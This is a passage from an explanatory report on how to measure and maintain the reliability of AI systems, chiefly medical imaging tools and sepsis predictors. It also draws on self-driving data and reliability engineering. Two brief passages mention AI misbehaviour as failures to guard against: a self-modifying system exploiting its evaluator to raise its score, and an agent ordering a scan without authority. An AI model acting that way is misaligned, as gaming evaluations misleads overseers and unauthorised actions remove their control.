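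Each row also describes only one failure, while the worst cases can combine several. If the tool misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist trusts the mark, the time limit in the first row doesn't help, because somebody read the scan in time.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by looking for failures at four levels: the technical components, the working loop in which a system checks its results and decides when to stop, the conduct of agents, and the wider network and its governance. Few of the triage tool's possible failures fall under conduct while it only sorts a list. If the hospital later lets it order CT scans by itself, the table will need new rows, including one for ordering a scan without authority.

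### Reporting failures and checking repairs

No team thinks of every possible failure in advance, so a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) collects the failures that happen in use. Staff report each one, engineers look for the cause and fix it, and then they check later records to see whether the fix worked. This check is easy to get wrong. Suppose radiologists report 20 missed collapsed lungs before the supplier retrains the model and 10 afterwards. The number of misses has halved, but if there were 400 collapsed lungs before and 250 afterwards, the miss rate has fallen only from 5% to 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

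Engineers call improvement through repeated repairs "reliability growth", and they fit curves to it to predict the next failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, 0.26% after its third and 0.077% after its sixth. On their curve, each repair divides the failure rate by about four. To meet the ten-hour target above, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. (This matches the earlier figure by coincidence.) That estimate is optimistic, because the curve's failure rate after the sixth repair is only about a third of the measured rate.

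Reliability growth models have had practical uses at more modest levels of reliability. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, combined reliability predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and applied them to the Space Shuttle's flight software. He presented the predictions as a way to increase trust in the software, a smaller claim than proving a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

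For AI, Pan and colleagues count retraining a model, changing its instructions or narrowing its permissions as repairs. Such repairs can cause new failures, so they want records to show which version was running when each failure occurred. They likewise treat every change that a self-modifying system keeps as a new version that needs independent tests, partly because a higher score may only mean that the system has found a way to exploit its evaluator.

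### Four companies' self-driving records

In their analysis of Californian test cars, Pan and colleagues measured each company's exposure, or opportunity to fail, by the distance it drove. They modelled its disengagements in month *t* as

> expected disengagements = miles driven × *e*^(α + β*t*)

Here α sets the company's starting rate and β its monthly trend. A negative β means fewer disengagements per mile over time. The ranges in the last column follow from the reported standard errors.

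| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but its rate was seven times as high. If Cruise's rate fell steadily, as assumed in the model, it dropped by about four-fifths over the two years.

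The simplest version of the model assumes that monthly counts vary only as much as independent random events would. Waymo's counts had about twice that variance and Pony AI's about three times, perhaps because bad months clustered or the companies changed their routes. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard errors by the square root of that ratio, so Waymo's apparent decline doesn't count as progress. They recommend that an engineer in this position keep monitoring.

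A company's rate also depends on more than its software. A cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a dangerous manoeuvre goes unrecorded if nobody takes over. A company could also lower its rate by moving its tests to quieter streets. Pan and colleagues warn against adding crashes to the same count, because crashes are much rarer and more severe. The data are seven years old, so they are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to today's cars.

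### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Suppose users report that one product missed ten collapsed lungs and another missed two, but the first read a million scans and the second read 10,000. The first then had one reported miss per 100,000 scans, and the second had one per 5,000. A buyer who didn't know the number of scans might choose the worse product. Even these rates could mislead if one product's users report failures more diligently.

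The National Academies mention that US self-driving companies have reported more than 3,000 crashes since 2021, but without mileage, that figure can't show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Pan and colleagues cite an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about fares and a consultancy report that contained invented references. Such incidents are useful entries in a failure analysis because they show that a failure is possible and often what caused it. Estimating how often a chatbot fails also requires counting the conversations that went well. For AI agents, the count could be hours of work or tool calls, but Pan and colleagues know of no public collection that records these over time alongside real failures.

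### Putting the argument together

In a reliability case, a developer explains in writing why the evidence supports a claim about the system. When the claim is about harm, this is called a safety case. The National Academies give UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example. It requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim, so a reviewer can follow the argument and challenge its weakest step. Pan and colleagues write a case for the Californian cars that covers their intended function, operating envelope, definition of failure, measurements, test data, monitoring and limits.

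People who write such a case have an interest in its success, so the National Academies want a separate team to carry out the checks and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. Broad agreement between the teams is some evidence that they haven't left out anything obvious, though people with the same training may overlook the same things.

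### Where AI breaks the assumptions

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability engineer needs no new statistical method to start working on AI, although some old terms, such as accelerated testing, need new meanings. A manufacturer can run a component at high temperature for a few weeks and use known physics to estimate how it will age over years at normal temperature. For AI, testers can run more cases than normal use would produce, corrupt the inputs, or add bad weather and software faults. These tests find weaknesses faster, but no comparable law converts failures on corrupted images into a failure rate on ordinary ones.

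Testers can check ordinary software against a written specification. A machine-learning component has training examples instead, which the National Academies call an incomplete specification because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the model behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its examples, but it may not have learned what they intended. For example, one system that appeared to tell bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

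Testers can't list the inputs in advance either, because new vehicles and new diseases keep appearing. A detector for unfamiliar inputs helps, but the National Academies describe a paradox in testing one. Once engineers collect an unfamiliar input, they usually want to train on it, and then it is no longer unfamiliar. They can hold some examples back for testing, but they have to assume that future surprises will resemble those examples, which they can't check before the system is in use.

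Failures also cluster, which undermines the rule of three. If 3,000 test images come from 300 patients, and the model gets either all or none of a patient's ten images right, the test amounts to 300 trials. A test with no failures would support a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. Failures can also spread between components. In a driving simulation that Pan and colleagues summarise, researchers put errors into modules that detect objects or locate the car. A model in which one module's errors could trigger errors in another fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent.

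Each update shortens the track record available for the current version of a model. If a supplier changes its model every month, each version reads about 1,200 of the hospital's X-rays, and even a month without failures supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 400. Evidence from earlier versions may still be useful, but the supplier has to show that the versions are very similar.

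The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot reach the reliability that safety-critical industries expect. They blame statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events, and a gap in methods and culture between the people who build models and the people who certify machines. They call for a new engineering discipline that combines the two fields, and for new standards and test methods. Their report covers what was known at the end of 2024. Models have improved since then, but proving a very low failure rate is still a problem.

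This sounds much gloomier than Pan and colleagues' view, but the two partly address different questions. A failure analysis and a good failure log are useful at any level of reliability, and a hospital can test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if it has enough confirmed cases. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm a rate of one in a billion for ordinary software either. Yet people fly safely on aircraft that depend on such software. At the 2022 accident rate quoted by the National Academies, someone who took a flight every day would, on average, fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

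AI also weakens the evidence that aviation uses in place of impossible tests, and this is the harder problem. An assessor can trace a line of conventional code back to a requirement, but can't do this for one of a neural network's millions of parameters. Until somebody finds a substitute, the safest design is one in which the AI component doesn't need an extremely low failure rate, as with the steering and the emergency brake. Pan and colleagues describe their recommended controls for agents as sound practice, but say nobody has yet measured how they affect failure rates in real use.

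The National Academies also propose dividing the conditions in which a system will operate into scenarios and setting stricter accuracy targets where errors would do more harm. A car maker could demand far fewer errors on pedestrians crossing at night than on parked cars, and collect its training and test data to match. Good results on easy roads would then not make up for bad ones at crossings. This approach would also require much more testing, because each scenario with a target of 1 error in 1,000 needs its own 3,000 error-free trials, and 200 such scenarios would need 600,000.

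## Why medical imaging and diagnosis raise the bar

Testing for missed breast cancers takes even longer, because only women who have cancer count as trials. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have it, a programme has to screen 500,000 women to collect 3,000 trials.

### Rare disease

Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer. It finds about 5 of the cancers (0.9 × 6 = 5.4) and raises about 50 false alarms (0.05 × 994), so only one flagged woman in ten has cancer. If the clinic then buys a new scanner and specificity drops to 90%, false alarms double to about 99, and only one flagged woman in 19 has cancer. That five-point drop, which might look small in a contract, would nearly double the number of follow-up appointments. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based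 mammography screening* points out that false alarms can also cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary invasive procedures.

Misses take much longer to measure than false alarms. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need

> 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 864 cancers

At 6 cancers per 1,000 screens, measuring sensitivity that precisely takes about 144,000 screens. A service that screens 10,000 women a year would need more than 14 years, and the supplier would have replaced the software several times by then. By the same formula, measuring a specificity of 95% takes about 460 healthy women, whom the service would see in two and a half weeks. A clinic can therefore notice a jump in false alarms long before it could notice a similar fall in sensitivity.

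Checking each group of patients separately takes even more cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on past mammograms of 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service. They estimate that measuring sensitivity in one subgroup to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That second figure looks too low, since screening found only 876 cancers in their data. At that rate, a subgroup would need 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. Women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers, too few to show whether the software worked as well for them as for others.

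### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A medical model can learn to rely on clues that have nothing to do with the disease, much as the earlier system recognised bears by the snow behind them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can happen with chest X-rays. The study used images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% did. A model that could recognise which hospital an image came from could therefore use that to predict who was likely to have pneumonia.

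Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of two hospitals. They also ranked the X-rays by likelihood of pneumonia using only the hospital. This gave an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. When it was tested on each source separately, so that the hospital was no longer a clue, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

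Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on data from the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on data from the training hospitals but not on data from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the experiment is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the misleading result.

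The same problem returned during the pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests one way this could happen. If a hospital keeps one X-ray machine in its COVID ward, a model can learn to recognise that machine's images instead of the disease.

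Models still perform worse at new hospitals, even though developers have learned to look for shortcuts since these older ones were built. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) cites performance losses of up to 24% on outside data. It also warns that researchers tend not to publish negative results, so the published record probably looks better than actual practice.

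Google's mammography software had a milder version of the problem. Its developers trained it on images from many regions and manufacturers, and its results were similar on machines from three companies. But on a newer model from one of those companies, it flagged 10.9% of women for further tests, compared with 6.3% on the older model.

Kelly and colleagues next ran the software at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using data from around 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

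The software still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had on the older data, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times. A new threshold can fix this kind of fault, but not a model that has learned to recognise the hospital. But the London study included only 73 cancers, so a modest loss of ranking ability could have gone unnoticed.

General-purpose models can also use clues outside the image. GPT-5 scored above chance on Gu and colleagues' image questions even without the images, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can read scans.

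### Missed patients behind a good average

Suppose a test set contains 100 collapsed lungs. In 80 of them, a doctor has already put in a drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A program that finds all 80 of these but only 10 of the other 20 has a sensitivity of 90%. But its sensitivity is only 50% for untreated patients, who need the alert most. This difference can't be measured from labels that record only "collapsed" or "normal".

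Breast screening has a similar division between cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which appear between a normal result and the next screening. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. It gave the highest score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 40.0% of the interval cancers, or 79.9% of all the cancers. A program that mostly repeats what radiologists already find would do well on average but add little.

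Reported averages leave out some patients. Kelly and colleagues excluded women who had breast implants or whose images were too poor to use, and their London analysis covered 9,266 of 10,878 cases. A hospital still has to examine patients like those left out, so it can't completely give up its second human reader.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and untreated damage can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed software that could grade a photograph in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

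In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to learn how the clinics' surroundings and routines affected the software, the nurses and the patients. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

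*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that the software rejected more than 20% of patients' images because of problems such as variable lighting. If a nurse photographs 50 patients in a day, at least ten don't get the quick result the software was installed to provide. The nurse has to try again or send them to a specialist, which may mean another journey and another day off work. Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but a clinic that can't darken a room or replace its camera will keep getting rejections.

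An accuracy test can easily miss this problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such software on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. Using only gradable images is a sensible way to compare software with specialists, but it leaves out the images that caused trouble in the clinics.

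*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed patients through the whole process between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its recommendation immediately, and a regional specialist checked every image as a safeguard. Patients could be referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image, so those whose images could not be graded still had a next step. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred.

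The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both. This is strong evidence that the software can work in ordinary clinics when specialists check every image, but the need for those checks makes it weaker evidence that the software saves specialists time. A published comment, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists the expected benefits among the study's unanswered questions, including whether patients are more likely to keep an appointment if they hear about it immediately.

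### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that several outside teams, including one that published in 2021, then found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

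One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order helps the model score well on old records but makes its warning less useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they chose the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

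| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four hospitals, but a threshold that suited one would have been badly wrong at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer.

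Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left those cases out. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.6 × 0.699), not 60%. The excluded share might be even larger at a hospital with a slow laboratory.

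False alarms were common at all four health systems, where staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. Blocking repeated alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but didn't make each one more likely to be right. All four systems had retrained the model before using it, so these results don't cover hospitals that skip that step. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

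*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at another US health system, Mass General Brigham. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. They raised the overall AUROC, but doctors need more help with the patients who are admitted.

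### When the right answer is uncertain or late

Counting a model's errors requires knowing the right answers, and for sepsis even experts disagree about what counts. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same patients and the same predictions:

| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
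| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A supplier could truthfully quote any of the three scores. SEP-1 gives the best score but counts fewer than half as many patients as Sepsis-3.

The model can also influence the diagnosis used to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors have taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Some false alarms might therefore be recorded as correct predictions, and a patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated wouldn't count as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that sepsis rates changed little after the hospitals installed the new model, so the effect was probably not large.

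Labels for scans can be unreliable too. Zuluaga and colleagues point out that experts make mistakes when they are tired and may follow different guidelines. In many large collections, no expert has labelled the images directly. The NIH's pneumonia labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports, and Zech and colleagues trained a similar program for Mount Sinai on only 405 hand-labelled reports.

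Small labelling errors matter most when the disease is rare. Suppose 1% of the 994 healthy women in the screening example are wrongly labelled as having cancer. That adds about 10 false cancers to the 6 real ones. A perfect program would flag only the real ones, so its sensitivity would appear to be 38% (6 of 16).

In screening, a missed cancer may also go undiscovered for years because the woman gets a normal result. Kelly and colleagues therefore followed women for 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screening.

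| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the software had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The software's sensitivity was 91.3% or 54.1%, depending on how long the researchers followed the women. The higher figure counts only cancers that people had already found, so it leaves out any that everyone missed. The lower figure includes cancers found later, and may understate the software's performance because some of them may have been invisible or absent at the first mammogram. Over the full period, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. Buyers should therefore not compare sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods.

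Short follow-up also undercounts the software's successes. If the software flags a cancer that two radiologists miss, the flag looks like a false alarm until the woman receives a diagnosis. But some of its correct flags may have been luck, because when it flagged women who later had an interval cancer, it had marked the exact spot only 58.1% of the time.

### How much a human check adds

Hospitals often rely on a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, can weaken that protection. Suppose the software and the radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. If they work independently, both miss the same cancer 1% of the time. Now suppose the radiologist accepts half of the software's "normal" results without a careful look. The share of cancers that both miss becomes

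> 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055, or 5.5%

The hospital still has two checks on paper, but more than five times as many cancers get past them.

Experience with the software can make this bias worse. Using the program from the screening example, a radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year would see about 9,440 correct "normal" results and 6 wrong ones. A "normal" result would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so trusting it would usually seem reasonable. Wrong results would also be too rare for a hospital to measure the bias from ordinary work.

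A controlled study has to include wrong software results on purpose. Researchers can give radiologists comparable sets of mammograms with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none, and compare their answers. If the radiologists find 85% of cancers without help but only 65% when the software wrongly labels the mammograms "normal", the wrong suggestions have lowered their detection rate by 20 percentage points. The test set needs a much higher proportion of cancers than a real clinic has, which may make the radiologists more alert than usual, so the effect in practice could be larger.

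People can also trust software too little. Stogiannos and colleagues list both this and overreliance among the causes of failure. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that staff at Duke University's hospital got so many pop-up sepsis warnings that they learned to dismiss them. Duke's researchers built a more selective system that alerts specialist nurses, who then tell the doctors. Distrust is the bigger worry with alerts, which are mostly wrong, while overtrust is the bigger worry with "normal" results, which are nearly always right.

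Studies that combine old human readings with new software results can't capture either reaction. In British screening, two people read each mammogram. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with software. The new pairing found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed and missed 40 that they had found. Total reading time fell by about a third, even though the software and the remaining reader disagreed more often and a panel had to settle more cases. But the first readers had made their decisions years earlier, without software. Radiologists who know a program will check their work might read differently.

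### What the MASAI trial found

A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing whole ways of working, including the software's effect on the people using it. The largest in breast screening is MASAI, in Sweden. Its final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support.

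Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram cut their reading work by 44%. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and pointed out suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
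| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the rest come from Gommers and colleagues.

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support narrowly met the criterion.

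The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as a finding, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance, and the expert panel correctly describes it as non-significant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively.

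The rise in sensitivity is better supported. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. But if some of those cancers would never have harmed the women, finding them would raise the sensitivity without helping anyone. The panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue.

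MASAI is the strongest evidence for medical imaging AI discussed here, and addresses several of the doubts above. The researchers waited for interval cancers, assessed the work of radiologists and software together, and found no increase in false alarms. A hospital that used the same software in the same way, on similar women, could reasonably expect similar results.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results don't support letting the software clear women by itself. The results also come from version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5% against 87.1%), but to about the same share of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between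 screenings (44.5% against 45.0%). So an update can improve the software's scoring of cancers that radiologists already find without improving it for those they miss.

### Whether AI should meet a higher bar than people

Human readers also miss many cancers. The German screening programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The share of women called back for more tests also varied, from 3.2% to 4.9%, among the five British services that Kelly and colleagues studied. In the Norwegian study, when the researchers set the software to raise as many false alarms as the first human reader, it found 68.3% of cancers and the reader found 68.6%.

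If a program finds more cancers than the current readers, with no more false alarms, rejecting it because it still misses some would leave women worse off, which supports holding AI to the human standard and no higher. Stogiannos and colleagues take roughly this position when they define failure as doing worse than radiologists on the same reference diagnoses, though they also count added costs and delays. There may also be nobody else to do the work. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to keep up double reading.

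The main argument for a higher bar is that copies of one program share the same blind spots. Suppose radiologists each miss 10% of cancers, in no particular pattern, and a program misses 8%, all in women with one unusual type of tissue. The program is better on average, but a woman whose cancer it misses will get the same wrong answer at a second hospital that uses it, whereas a second radiologist would have a 90% chance of finding her cancer. Kelly and colleagues also worry about unnoticed blind spots, and point to trouble with an older generation of computer aids for mammography.

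Claims that AI matches human readers can also be weaker than they sound. A review cited in *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, found that AI beat radiologists in studies where the radiologists read a set of test images (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81), but did only about as well as radiologists had done in real screening. Perhaps radiologists read differently when no patient depends on the answer.

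The permitted margin matters too. Kelly and colleagues set out to show that the software was no more than 5 percentage points worse than the first reader. The reader's specificity was 95.2%, so a program with 90.3% could have passed while raising twice as many false alarms. The software's actual specificity was 94.3%, which still means about a fifth more false alarms. A margin for false alarms should therefore limit how much their number can grow, because a small drop in specificity can mean a large increase in false alarms.

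A fair rule would require AI to match the average performance of the people it works with or replaces, measured across the whole workflow, and require more evidence about which patients get wrong results. In the British simulation, detecting 231 additional cancers while missing 40 that would otherwise have been found would be a clear improvement on average. But 35 of the 40 missed cancers were high-risk, and a hospital should find out whether those women had anything in common before it stops using a second reader.

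## Keeping a medical AI system reliable after installation

A hospital that buys a tool with good trial results still has to check whether it works on the hospital's own patients and machines, and then notice if it stops working. In an example with invented figures, a hospital uses the triage tool that moves X-rays with suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's list. The hospital reads 1,200 chest X-rays a month, 5% of them show a collapsed lung, and the contract guarantees a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

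### Testing before the launch

A local acceptance test checks whether the system performs as the supplier promised on the hospital's own cases. The hospital can use stored images, so the test doesn't have to affect anyone's care. Testing 1,000 consecutive X-rays would show how many false alarms to expect, but only about 50 would show a collapsed lung, which is too few to measure sensitivity well. The hospital should add another 150 X-rays of collapsed lungs from its archive. These should include cases that only a later scan revealed, or the test will be too easy.

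The hospital should separate the results by X-ray machine, by whether staff took the image at the bedside, and by whether the patient had a chest implant or a drain already in place. Small groups give weak evidence. If the tool finds all 20 collapsed lungs in patients with implants, its true sensitivity for them could be as low as 86%. It would have to find 29 out of 29 to support a claim of at least 90%.

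Before they see any results, staff should agree on what would stop the launch. Good reasons would be a sensitivity clearly below 90% or a result attached to the wrong patient. If the tool misses 10 of the 20 patients with implants but does well on everyone else, the hospital could still launch it, provided staff can reliably avoid using it on patients with implants.

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, set out a five-step test on behalf of five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand:

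1. Measure accuracy on local data, especially the share of flags that are right and the share of "normal" results that are right, because these are what radiologists notice.
2. Calculate the "enhanced detection rate", the number of true cases that only the tool found, divided by the number in the radiologists' reports. If the reports list 200 collapsed lungs and the tool correctly flags six others, the rate is 3%.
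3. Collect impressive finds, which they call "WOW" cases.
4. Sort the tool's mistakes into types, so that radiologists know what to expect.
5. Decide whether the tool is worth using.

The share of the tool's flags that are right depends heavily on how common collapsed lungs are among the patients it is used on. At this hospital that share would be 49%, but if only 1% of patients had a collapsed lung, it would be 15%. Brady and colleagues therefore suggest using such a tool only on inpatients, who have collapsed lungs more often.

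The final decision in the five steps depends mainly on the share of flags that are right and on the number and value of the "WOW" cases. These measures predict well whether radiologists will accept a tool, but they don't count the collapsed lungs that the tool missed. A hospital that follows the five steps should also require a minimum sensitivity.

Brady and colleagues want hospitals that can't run a full test to at least compare their scanners, patients and disease rates with those in the supplier's test. If the supplier tested only adults, for example, a children's hospital should be very reluctant to use the tool.

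### What a silent trial can reveal

In a silent trial, the tool analyses new images as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the results. This lets researchers check things they can't test with stored images, such as whether the right images reach the tool, how long results take, and how many patients it flags using images from today's machines. The London mammography study was a silent trial, and it led the researchers to raise the software's threshold.

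The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering silent trials as evidence for devices that use generative AI. Its list of possible evidence includes "shadow deployment", which is much the same thing (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

A one-month silent trial at this hospital would include about 60 collapsed lungs. If the tool flagged 54 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. A month is therefore long enough to find a serious fault, but not to confirm that the tool meets the contract's requirements.

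A silent trial also can't show how radiologists will use the tool's results. Once they can see them, they may read images marked normal less carefully, or ignore alerts. And if the tool flags a collapsed lung that the radiologist has missed, withholding the alert could harm the patient. A second radiologist could review such disagreements every day and tell the treating doctor when the tool is right. The trial would no longer be completely silent, but patients would be safer and the hospital would learn which reading was correct.

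### Monitoring when diagnoses arrive late

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a tool's inputs or performance after installation. Brady and colleagues tell users to expect a model's performance to decline as scanners, settings and patients change, even if the model itself doesn't. Hospitals can't calculate a tool's sensitivity on the day they use it, because that requires knowing which patients had the disease, so they have to rely on several less direct checks.

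| Check | When the result is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, image settings and patients' ages | At once | A new machine or a new kind of patient | A fault on images that seem ordinary |
| Share of X-rays flagged | Within weeks | A large change in the tool's output | Changes that cancel each other out |
| Disagreement with radiologists' reports | Within days | Misses that a radiologist caught | Misses that the radiologist shared |
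| Later scans, treatment and diagnoses | After weeks or years | Some misses that everyone shared | Patients who never return |

Software can do much of the routine work. It can read the scanner's make and settings from the data stored with each image, and search the radiologist's report for the same finding. Brady and colleagues also want hospitals to investigate images that the tool never processed, because these can reveal a fault in how images reach it.

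In a hypothetical hospital, a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain gets worse. According to the records, the trouble is limited to one of several CT scanners and began after a software upgrade to that machine. An overall accuracy figure would have combined that scanner's results with those from the unaffected scanners.

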